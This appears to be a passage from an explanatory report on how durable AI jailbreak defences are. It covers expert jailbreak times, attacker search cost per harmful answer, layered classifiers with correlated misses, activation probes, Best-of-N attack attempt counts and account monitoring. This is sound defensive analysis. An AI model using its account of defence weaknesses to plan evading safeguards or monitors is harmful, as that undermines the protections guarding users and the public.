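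That comparison covers two systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it doesn't describe a general trend. *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), by Davies, who works at the institute, gives times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. It also reports that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

More capable models are not reliably safer. In a public attack competition, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness across models. The UK AI Security Institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort developers put into building and testing defences. Its report covers models released up to October 2025, so the jailbreaking times it reports may be very different for the newest systems.

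### Durability as a cost to the attacker

If experts can eventually break every system, it makes sense to measure durability by how long an attacker must search per harmful answer. If a jailbreak takes *C* hours to find and produces *N* harmful answers before the developer blocks it, the search time is *C*/*N* hours per answer. A seven-hour search works out to about 25 seconds per answer if the jailbreak produces 1,000 answers, but 84 minutes if the developer blocks it after five. Faster repairs can therefore make a defence more durable, even if new jailbreaks are no harder to find.

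Safeguards are easier to repair when the detector is separate from the model. Reflection AI's probe has about 350,000 parameters, and the company can retrain it without changing the model. Anthropic can use the written rules behind its classifiers to generate new training examples when threats change. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving government testers access at several stages of development so that they can look for weaknesses repeatedly. Developers can't make such repairs to copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A repair also doesn't help if an attacker already got everything they wanted from one successful conversation.

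Extra layers raise the cost of the search itself, by an amount that depends on whether the layers fail on the same prompts. For two layers A and B,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{A fails})\times P(\text{B fails}\mid \text{A fails})$$

If two layers of defense each miss 10% of attacks and the misses are independent, 1% of attacks get through both. If the second layer misses half of the attacks that the first misses, 5% get through. A probe that reads the guarded model's activations could miss the same attacks as the model, since a request that the model represents as harmless may also be classified as harmless by the probe. This is a reason to add a separate classifier that reads the text.

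Monitoring makes repeated attempts riskier for an attacker. Best-of-N, the random-change attack, used up to 7,200 tries per request against LAT models. On a hosted service, that would give the developer many chances to notice and close the account. If the service had a 1% chance of catching each attempt and closed the account as soon as it caught one, an account would last 100 attempts on average.

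The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong defences on the most capable models can delay widespread misuse even if they can't prevent it. It calls the delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can prepare. By this standard, a defence that experts break in seven hours may still be worth having, particularly if novices would need far longer.

The institute attributes the recent progress to a combination of safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks. Results from deployed systems therefore can't show how much each contributed, and they provide no evidence about LAT unless a developer used it. To isolate LAT's effect, researchers would need to have equally skilled attackers spend the same amount of time on two versions of the same system, one with LAT and one without.
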